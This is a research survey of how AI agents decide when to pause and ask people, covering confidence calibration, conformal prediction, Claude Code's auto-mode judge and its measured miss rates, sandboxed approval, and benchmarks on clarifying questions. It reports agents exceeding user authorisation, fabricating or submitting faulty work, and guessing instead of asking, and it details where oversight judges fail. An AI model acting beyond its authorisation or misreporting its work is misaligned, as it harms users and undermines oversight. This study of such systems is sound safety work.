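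Coding agents have been overconfident when estimating whether a task succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three models, all since superseded, and had a second copy of each model review the finished work. The reviewers predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, while the actual rates were 22% to 35%. Across all the ways the researchers asked for predictions, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a trigger that paused only below 70% would have missed those failures.

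Confidence tended to fall while the agents worked, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard correction that maps reported scores to observed success rates almost eliminated the calibration error. But it couldn't make the scores better at ranking successes above failures. Given a random success and a random failure, that model's reviewer scored the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

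Training can also improve the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model by rewarding it when the confidence it stated at each step was close to the eventual outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). In a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent's confidence predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but distinguished much less reliably between good and bad attempts at the same task. Its score is therefore better suited to deciding who should take a task than to stopping an attempt that is going wrong. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead compute confidence from features of the agent's whole run, and achieved better calibration than earlier methods on eight benchmarks.

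The score also has to measure the right kind of doubt. Matsnev's method scores doubt about the action separately from doubt about the request. Matsnev tested it on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, and measured the results with F1, which penalises both needless and missing questions. Averaged over five models, the separate scores improved F1 by 73% over a single score.

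Another way to estimate confidence is to have the model propose an action several times and count how often the proposals agree. This multiplies the computation needed, so Younesi's system takes extra samples only when signals that need less computation are inconclusive. Agreement is also weak evidence if the proposals share a mistake. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began on a task, whether it would succeed. The models agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

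Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a case, with records of past cases. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measures whether this activity is closer to an agent's past failures or to its past successes. Before work began, the measure rated a task that would fail as riskier than one that would succeed in 75% of random pairs for one small model and 60% for another. For individual steps during the work, the figures were 61% and 58%. Real detectors are thus far from the perfect one that Plaut and colleagues' guarantees require. This one also needs the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

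### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. KnowNo discards every option whose probability is below a threshold and calls the rest the prediction set. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, the robot asks the person to choose between them.

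The threshold comes from 400 practice scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. If the designer accepts failure in 15% of cases, the program picks the highest threshold that the correct option met in at least 341 of the 400 scenarios. Suppose this threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both meet it and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

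If a new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of meeting the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This figure is an average over all the practice sets that could have been drawn, so Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to be 99% confident that the guarantee holds for the set they drew. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

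With a worse language model, the robot asks for help more often, but the guarantee still holds. In the kitchen scenarios, KnowNo met the 85% target for planning with two language models, asking for help in 67% of cases with one and 86% with the other. A comparison method that used raw confidence scores needed help in 81% of cases to match the success rate KnowNo reached with help in 67%.

The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it gives little information about how often the robot fails when it acts alone. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and fails in 15%, all the failures could be among the 33% it handles alone, and it would then fail in 45% of those. An operator who wants to limit unsupervised mistakes would need a different guarantee.

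Several things can void the guarantee:

- The new scenarios may differ from the practice ones, for example because the robot has moved to another kitchen.
- The person may answer wrongly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the person errs in 5% of those, the success rate can fall by about 3 percentage points.
- The robot may overlook an object or fail to carry out its plan. In the kitchen tests it chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

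Much of the later work on robots tries to improve the model's confidence so that it asks for help less often. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, *Introspective Planning* gives the model stored examples of reasoning about ambiguous tasks, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the model for use with conformal prediction.

Other papers address new cases that differ from the practice ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to practice examples that resemble the new prompts. This brought the results closer to the promised level, but the method needs enough prompts from the new setting to estimate the difference. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of known kinds of case, with a guarantee that depends on how well a classifier recognises each kind.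 It is still common to assume that practice and test cases are interchangeable. The guarantee in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, requires this.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines a list with a second model that judges actions. It was optional when Anthropic introduced it, but by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in it. An action goes through up to four steps:

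1. An allow-list lets through actions that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later. The user's own rules still apply unless they are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. A fast filter examines everything else. A language model answers yes or no to whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter says to block, a slower check gives the model the same information again and has it reason before deciding.
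4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives a refusal with the reason, and approvals return to the person after 3 in a row or 20 in a session.

The judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they might persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and the output because it can contain hostile instructions. But the judge therefore lacks some relevant facts. If the user never named a job, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in the cluster's list or made it up. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so it should block the deletion in the "cancel my job" incident. Anthropic has since given the judge a few more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard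 unsaved work.

Anthropic tested the pipeline on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the reasoning check added, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

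The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. It missed 81% of the unsafe actions. Some of these never reached the judging model, but the model still missed 70% of the unsafe actions that did, and it stopped 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to their test's focus on ambiguous tasks. Anthropic later strengthened the judge after outside testers attacked it, and reports that its miss rate on their synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Even so, in an experiment by Anthropic, people approving actions by hand missed far more dangerous commands than auto mode did.

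### When dangerous actions are rare

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most stops can be false alarms, because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full pipeline would stop 83% of the dangerous ones, or about 8, and 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 40, so about one stop in six would be justified. The fast filter alone would stop about 9 dangerous actions and 849 harmless ones, so about one stop in 92 would be justified.

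The share of justified stops changes a great deal with the number of dangerous actions, even though the error rates stay the same.

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Fast filter: dangerous and harmless actions stopped | Fast filter: justified stops | Full pipeline: dangerous and harmless actions stopped | Full pipeline: justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 850 | 0.1% | 0.8 and 40 | 2% |
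| 10 | 9 and 849 | 1% | 8 and 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 93 and 842 | 10% | 83 and 40 | 68% |

As agents make fewer dangerous mistakes, a larger share of pauses will be false alarms unless the trigger also improves. If every pause went to a person, that person would see almost only harmless actions, which encourages approval fatigue.

In the middle row, the reasoning check prevents 809 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. The check is worth having unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. For an agent that can delete a company's database, the harm could easily exceed that ratio, particularly since a false alarm in auto mode usually leads only to a retry.

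The limit of 20 refusals is another reason for the reasoning check. With the fast filter alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit in about 235 actions and have to go back to the person. With the full pipeline, this would take about 5,000 actions.

### Judging effects instead of commands

More careful reasoning doesn't help if the judge lacks the relevant information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. The command runs a project script whose contents differ between workspaces, so in one workspace it deletes only those files, while in another it deletes the source code too. A judge that reads only the command has identical evidence in both cases, so by Ferrando's proof the judge can't be right about both.

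Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It then gives the judging model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed or deleted. If the judge approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other approval systems on 682 programming tasks that could lead to harm. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The share was 15.0% with a rule-based checker, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode and Caper used the same judging model, so the difference between them doesn't come from a better judging model.

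They also built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a safe twin with the same request and command. Without the report, Caper's judge blocked 62% of the safe twins, and 18% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1% of the twins, and harm fell to 8%. When the judge had to predict the effects from the files instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 62% of the twins.

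A typical decision takes about three seconds. The method works only where the system can undo a trial run, which rules out sending an email or making a payment. A trial run also shows what a command does but not whether the user wanted it, so it could show the judge that train-v2 would disappear but not whether that was the right job.

### Asking a stronger model first

A paused case can go to a more capable model before it goes to a person. Wang and colleagues do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small model works by default, and a more expensive one, Claude Opus 5, takes over when the case resembles the small model's past failures. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, one small model completed 37.4% of tasks alone and 73.7% with this system, which handed over 64% of them. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9%, so the combination did about as well and cost 19% less.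 Handing over the same share of tasks at random gave a success rate of only 61.7%, so the signal was useful even though it ranked cases only modestly well.

In Wang and colleagues' system, the small model keeps monitoring after the hand-off to the strong model. Every three steps, the program checks whether the small model's internal activity resembles its activity during past failures. If so, the program discards the strong model's next action and has the strong model reconsider with more reasoning. This raised the success rate from 67.9% to 73.7% at little extra cost.

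Younesi's system decides at each step whether to pass that action to a larger model, rather than handing over the rest of the task. It estimates the chance of failure from token probabilities, validation checks, agreement between samples, earlier errors and the riskiness of the action. On 100 scripted office tasks, the small model alone completed 48% and the larger model alone completed 82%. Together they completed 69% when the system passed 30% of actions to the larger model. Passing the same share at random reached 60%, but the test was too small to rule out that the nine-point difference was due to chance.

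Both systems estimate whether the small model will fail, not whether the larger one will succeed. If a task is too hard for both, escalating it wastes money. Younesi's design asks the user when neither model's proposal meets the safety conditions, but the two models can agree on a wrong proposal that looks safe. A stronger model can supply skill, and sometimes facts the weaker one overlooked, but cases that depend on what the user meant or on a missing permission should go directly to the operator.

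## Do AI agents ask for help at the right moments?

An outside check can stop an agent from cancelling the wrong job only if something about the command looks wrong. When the command is valid but the user's request could refer to either of two jobs, the agent itself has to notice the ambiguity and ask. In tests from 2026, agents mostly asked too little, and many of their questions were about things they didn't need to know. The newest models do much better on the main benchmark for this skill, but on other recent benchmarks agents still guess when they could have asked.

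### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues, at the AI data company Scale AI, published HiL-Bench in April 2026. Each of its coding and database tasks contains three to five planted gaps. The agent can ask a question at any time through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare the question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Overly broad questions count as irrelevant, and one question can fill at most one gap.

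The benchmark's score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that those questions fill. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent fills four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so it scores 33%. An agent that fills four gaps with five questions scores 80%.

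Trinh and colleagues ran each task with all the missing information supplied and again with only the ask_human tool. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, along with its Ask-F1.

| Model | Databases: information supplied | Databases: must ask | Databases: Ask-F1 | Coding: information supplied | Coding: must ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
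| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The pass rates fall so far partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the database gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, it would fill all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate.

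An agent needs two separate skills, noticing a gap and asking about it, and the models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and confidently built on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them targeted a gap. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and carried on. In 20 of its failures on database tasks, it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and in 8 of these it submitted its work despite clear evidence of errors.

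Later models have improved, though unevenly. When it had to ask, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks and filled 53% of the gaps, compared with 9% and 25% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 passed 27%, up from 24% for Opus 4.6, but its Ask-F1 fell from 44% to 42%. In the latest ranking from Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, GPT-6 Astra scored 65 and the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 80. Both exceed the best overall pass rate (29%) and Ask-F1 (53%) in the original paper.

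Since every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can leave the user alone when the instructions are complete.

### How long an answer stays useful

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They used 84 task variants whose instructions left out information about the goal, an input such as a data source, a constraint such as a threshold, or the background. The agents couldn't ask for this information. Instead, the researchers supplied it at a chosen point, set as a percentage of the number of actions the model normally took with complete instructions. They ran four models more than 6,000 times in total.

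Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on the missing information:

**value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on it)**

Suppose a user asks for a quarterly report and means fiscal quarters, but the agent starts building a table for calendar quarters. If the agent had asked at the start which quarters to use, the user's answer would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half of the agent's actions so far depend on the wrong assumption, the same answer can now raise it by at most 20 points.

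The table shows success rates on tasks with missing goals or inputs for two of the study's three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has code repair tasks. As in HiL-Bench, success means passing at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing information | No answer | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
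| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal raises success from 0.40 to 0.78 when it comes 10% of the way through the run, but gives no benefit by 70%. An answer about inputs adds 0.13 at 10% and only 0.03 at 30% and 50%, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that such answers keep their value until about halfway. The samples are small. The goal results come from 18 pairings of a model with a task, so the difference between success rates of 0.44 and 0.39 is a single pairing.

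The early deadline for goals doesn't appear on SWE-Bench Pro, where even an answer that arrives 90% of the way through the run is much better than none. This is partly because some of these tasks normally take a single action, so the answer always arrives at the first action, whatever timing was assigned. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, success rates were so low that timing made no clear difference. The general advice to ask early is plausible, but the 10% figure comes from one kind of task.

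Asking early also conflicts with the finding from HiL-Bench that many gaps become visible only once the agent explores the database. An agent can reconcile the two by exploring before it builds anything, because reading a database's structure can reveal a gap before writing the report commits the agent to an assumption. On the short MCP-Atlas tasks, however, the agent is 10% of the way through the run by its first or second action, which leaves little time to explore.

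Gulati and colleagues also let three older models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals, based on combined results from all three benchmarks. But on TheAgentCompany, even early answers about the goal didn't help, so these sessions don't show that late questions caused failures. Sonnet 4.5 asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often (11% of sessions against 3%).

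### Three benchmarks from late 2026

More recent models still ask few questions when acting for a particular user. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a simulated iPhone and a history of 3,051 events from its owner's life. The benchmark's 130 requests leave out details, only some of which are in the history. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations but has to ask for the time and number of guests.

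The tasks averaged 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents contacted the user only 0.08 to 0.35 times per task. Claude Opus 5 asked for 44% of these details, the most of any agent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 11%, the least. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' requests for information were necessary. Opus 5 completed 92% of the required operations but fully succeeded on only 48% of the tasks, because it often made choices that were wrong for the user.

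In some failures, the agent identified a missing detail but guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then justified guessing instead. In other failures, the agent didn't identify that there was a choice to make. One agent had to book a round trip without being told the dates and accepted the ones the app had filled in. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, which is a more obvious problem than a date the app has already filled in.

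An agent can also guess correctly when it should have asked, so a successful result can hide the missing question. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out browser tasks while receiving first-person video, as if from the user's smart glasses. In 28 of the tasks, the user's request could refer to more than one object, and one question would have settled which the user meant. Six models attempted each of these tasks once, and across the 168 runs they asked three questions in total.

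Chen and colleagues then reviewed all 78 successes by four of the models. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two still matched the request. Only three followed an answer from the user. The four models succeeded in 70% of their runs on these tasks, so their guesses were better than a coin toss. Guessing at those odds may be acceptable for a shopping cart that the user can easily correct. But asking would have used only one of the 20 available steps, and these models typically needed about ten.

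Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, found that agents also ask the wrong questions. They took 74 web tasks and had a language model play 44 users, who made the requests in their own words. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.44 with the users' versions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

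### Making agents ask more

In iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues required the agent to identify what the user's history couldn't settle, and ask about it, before starting work. With this added step, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. It asked about 85% of the details that only the user could supply, up from 26%, but the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 42%.

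Across the 130 tasks, this works out to about 67 more necessary requests, 111 more unnecessary ones and 19 more successes. The user had to answer roughly nine extra requests for each additional success. That is worthwhile if a failed task is more trouble for the user than answering nine requests, which is likely for a wrong flight booking but less likely for a wrong playlist.

Li and colleagues got a different result when they required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. With the simulated users' requests, the share of requirements met fell from 0.434 to 0.421. One likely reason is that the agent had to ask something but didn't first have to work out what was missing. The main problem was also that the agent misapplied information it already had, which more questions don't fix. In 60% of the cases where a user's version scored lower than the original, the agent had tried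 to meet the requirements that the user mentioned but got at least one wrong. Only 17% of the cases were due solely to requirements that the user never mentioned, where more questions can help.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Benchmark designers know where an agent should have asked for help because they planted the gaps in its tasks, but in ordinary use nobody has a list of those moments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines when Claude Code stopped and when users interrupted it. A Claude model classified the reasons in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. The table lists the most common reasons.

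| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or correct the agent | 32% |
| To get test results or diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
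| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect the numbers.

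Asking more often on hard tasks doesn't show that an agent asks at the right moments. Suppose simple tasks have one gap and complex tasks have four. An agent that averages half a question on simple tasks and one on complex tasks asks twice as often when the work is hard, but it covers at most half of the gaps in the simple tasks and a quarter of those in the complex ones. On HiL-Bench's coding tasks, which had an average of 3.6 gaps, Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions but filled only 35% of the gaps.

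To judge whether Claude Code asks at the right moments, Anthropic would also need to know when it should have asked and didn't. User interruptions provide some evidence, since about a third of them supplied context or corrections, some of which the agent could have asked for. But if the agent guesses wrongly and the user doesn't notice, the records contain neither a question nor an interruption.

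The study also found that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more from the beginning, which could explain some of the difference.

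These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users who no longer approve each action have fewer chances to catch a wrong assumption, so they depend more on the agent to ask.

### Why agents learn to guess

Most benchmarks give an agent complete instructions and check only the final result. If an instruction is incomplete, the agent usually has nobody to ask. If its best guess would be right 30% of the time, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and stopping to ask scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however poor the odds. An agent trained on such scores will learn to guess. Trinh and colleagues point out that even when an agent can ask, a lucky guess can score the same as a question. The 69 lucky successes in EgoUseBench are an example.

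Some scoring systems also penalise pauses that the user wanted. In 11% of the PersonaCUABench cases that lost points, the user had asked the agent to stop, for example to review a draft. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it and the simulated user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the automatic checker recorded a failure. When GPT-6 Astra had the original, complete instructions, requiring it to ask a question lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472 on tasks such as sending emails or making bookings. The simulated user's answers had added constraints that weren't in the instructions.

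Benchmark designers can make guessing less likely to succeed. Agents can almost never pass a HiL-Bench task by guessing. In iPrefBench, the correct value differs from the app's default where possible, so an agent that accepts the default will usually fail. Both benchmarks also measure whether the agent's questions were necessary, which discourages agents from asking about everything.

Developers can also train agents to ask. During training, Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, a document that guides its training, also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Anthropic cites the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that this training works. But that comparison is between easy and hard tasks, not between models with and without the training, so it can't show how much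 the training contributed.

Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly, using Qwen3 32B, an open model that is small by current standards. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it also gained up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

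Precision, recall and the pass rate all improved on the new tasks. The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. The model had therefore learned something about when to ask that wasn't specific to one kind of work.

The size of the rewards determines how readily the model asks. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points at once and another 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore has a positive expected reward when the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. That threshold may suit a coding project where a wrong assumption wastes hours, but it could annoy someone who only wants to rename a file. A developer could raise the penalty for useless questions, but would still need a way to recognise them. Trinh and colleagues could recognise them because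 they had a list of every gap, which required trained annotators and several rounds of human review.

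## What does the system do while it waits, and how fast can a person take over?

An agent that asks a good question still has to do something until the answer arrives. On the cluster, asking "train-v2 or train-v2b?" pauses the agent while both jobs keep running, so the pause itself has consequences.

Suppose one of the two jobs is overwriting a colleague's files and doing 1 unit of damage per minute, deleting the wrong job would do 100 units, and the agent is 70% sure which job the user means. The expected damage from guessing is 30 units. Asking leads to 5 units if the user answers in five minutes and 60 if the user is at lunch for an hour. Ignoring the user's own errors and the damage that continues after a wrong guess, asking is better only if the answer comes within half an hour. If the cluster's software can suspend jobs and the agent has permission to do so, it can instead suspend both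 jobs and then ask. This creates a safe state to wait in, but leaves some machines idle.

### When no answer comes

The fallback matters most when the operator is asleep, busy or gone. There are four common designs.

| Design | What happens without an answer | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold indefinitely | Nothing, until someone responds | Irreversible actions that can wait | The work stalls and nobody notices |
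| Hold, then refuse | The request lapses at a deadline | Irreversible actions that other work depends on | A necessary action never happens |
| Hold, then proceed on a stated default | The system takes an option named in the question | Reversible actions | Silence takes the place of a decision |
| Continue in a reduced mode | The system keeps doing a safer part of the task | Time-critical work, especially with moving machinery | The reduced mode may be unsafe too |

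AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval steps without a timeout among common mistakes, because agents stall when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends passing the case to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For something like deleting a database, refusing the request at the deadline instead of holding it indefinitely lets other programs adjust to the refusal. It also keeps someone from approving a forgotten request weeks later while clearing out old messages.

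If nobody has answered by the deadline, whether to proceed or refuse depends on the same comparison as the decision to ask, but without the option of asking a person. If the action is right with probability p, a wrong action causes a loss of L, and failing to take a wanted action causes a loss of D, proceeding is better when (1 − p)L is less than pD. With p = 0.8, L = 100 and D = 10, the expected loss is 20 from proceeding and 8 from refusing, so the system should let the request lapse. For renaming a file, which anyone can undo, with p = 0.6, L = 4 and D = 3, the expected loss is 1.6 from proceeding and 1.8 from refusing, so the system should proceed.

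This calculation should use the probability the system had before it asked, because an operator who never saw the question has given no information about the answer. It is easy to build software that mistakenly treats ten minutes without a reply as consent. If the system then carries out the action that triggered the pause, the pause has only delayed that action. A better default is often a different action that is easier to undo. The agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to the bin instead of erasing it, or book a table that allows free cancellation.

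AWS sorts actions into three tiers: some run autonomously, some run while the operator receives a notice, and some need approval first. In the middle tier, the system proceeds by default without waiting, so the notice protects the user only if the operator reads it while the action can still be reversed.

A system doing time-critical work can rarely just stop and wait. A car at motorway speed keeps moving even if its automation stops driving, so it needs a reduced mode, such as slowing down in its lane. Software agents can also use reduced modes, by continuing with work that doesn't depend on the person's answer.

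### How agents record a pause

A person may take hours to answer. Few programs can keep a network connection open that long, and the computer may restart in the meantime. Protocols for agents therefore store the paused state so that either side can come back to it.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes version 1.0, which gives every task one of nine states. Two of these are "interrupted" states, in which the task needs either input or authorisation. They correspond to two causes of an indeterminate state, a missing fact and a missing permission. Four other states are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Google Cloud defines "rejected" as the agent's decision not to perform the task, so a refusal is separate from a pause. An interrupted task can continue when the operator replies, but a message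 to a task in a final state produces an error. If the fallback is to refuse and the software marks the task as rejected, an approval that arrives the next morning therefore can't restart it by accident.

Agents also delegate to agents that delegate further. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes a troubleshooting agent that needs approval to restart a payment service. The agent sets its own task to "authorisation required", the agent above it can do the same, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's own approval tool instead blocks a single call on a short timer while it sends a notification to a person's device. A request that passes through several agents could easily outlast that timer, so AGNTCY proposes moving the task to the interrupted state rather than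 letting the call fail.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. In the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a tool that needs more information ends the request by returning a result marked "input required", along with its questions and, if needed, a sealed block of saved state. The agent's software collects the answers and sends the request again with the answers and saved state, so the tool can continue without storing anything between requests. The tool must not rely on ever getting an answer.

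For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* gives the agent's software a task number it can store and reuse after a crash. Each task can have a limited lifetime, after which the tool may mark it as failed and delete it. Every question has its own key, and the tool should ignore an answer to a question it has since replaced. The tool has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to carry it out, so an operator who presses "cancel" during a pause can't assume that the work has stopped.

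Neither protocol has a field for what should happen if the person stays silent. The draft *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes one as part of a timed question called a whisper, which has a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an employee asks a company's question-answering bot whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as leave for a birth, and the policy doesn't cover it. The bot sends the personnel team three options: the same, different, or decide case by case. If nobody answers by the deadline, the bot uses "case by case", which is a sensible default because it commits the company to nothing.

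CHAP also lets an agent abstain and record why, with categories that include insufficient evidence, conflicting policies and a limit on the agent's authority. These reasons are useful to someone who later tries to reduce the number of pauses, because an agent that often lacks evidence needs better records, while one that often reaches the limit of its authority may need wider permissions. Shahid and colleagues require software to distinguish an abstention from silence, a timeout or a crash. The draft also has commands to pause, resume, take a snapshot and roll back. A rollback adds a correction to the record without erasing what happened before, so it can restore a document but can't recall an email. Shahid and colleagues describe the protocol as a draft that still needs pilots and comparative studies, so there is no evidence yet on whether timed questions lead to better decisions.

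### Approvals that go stale

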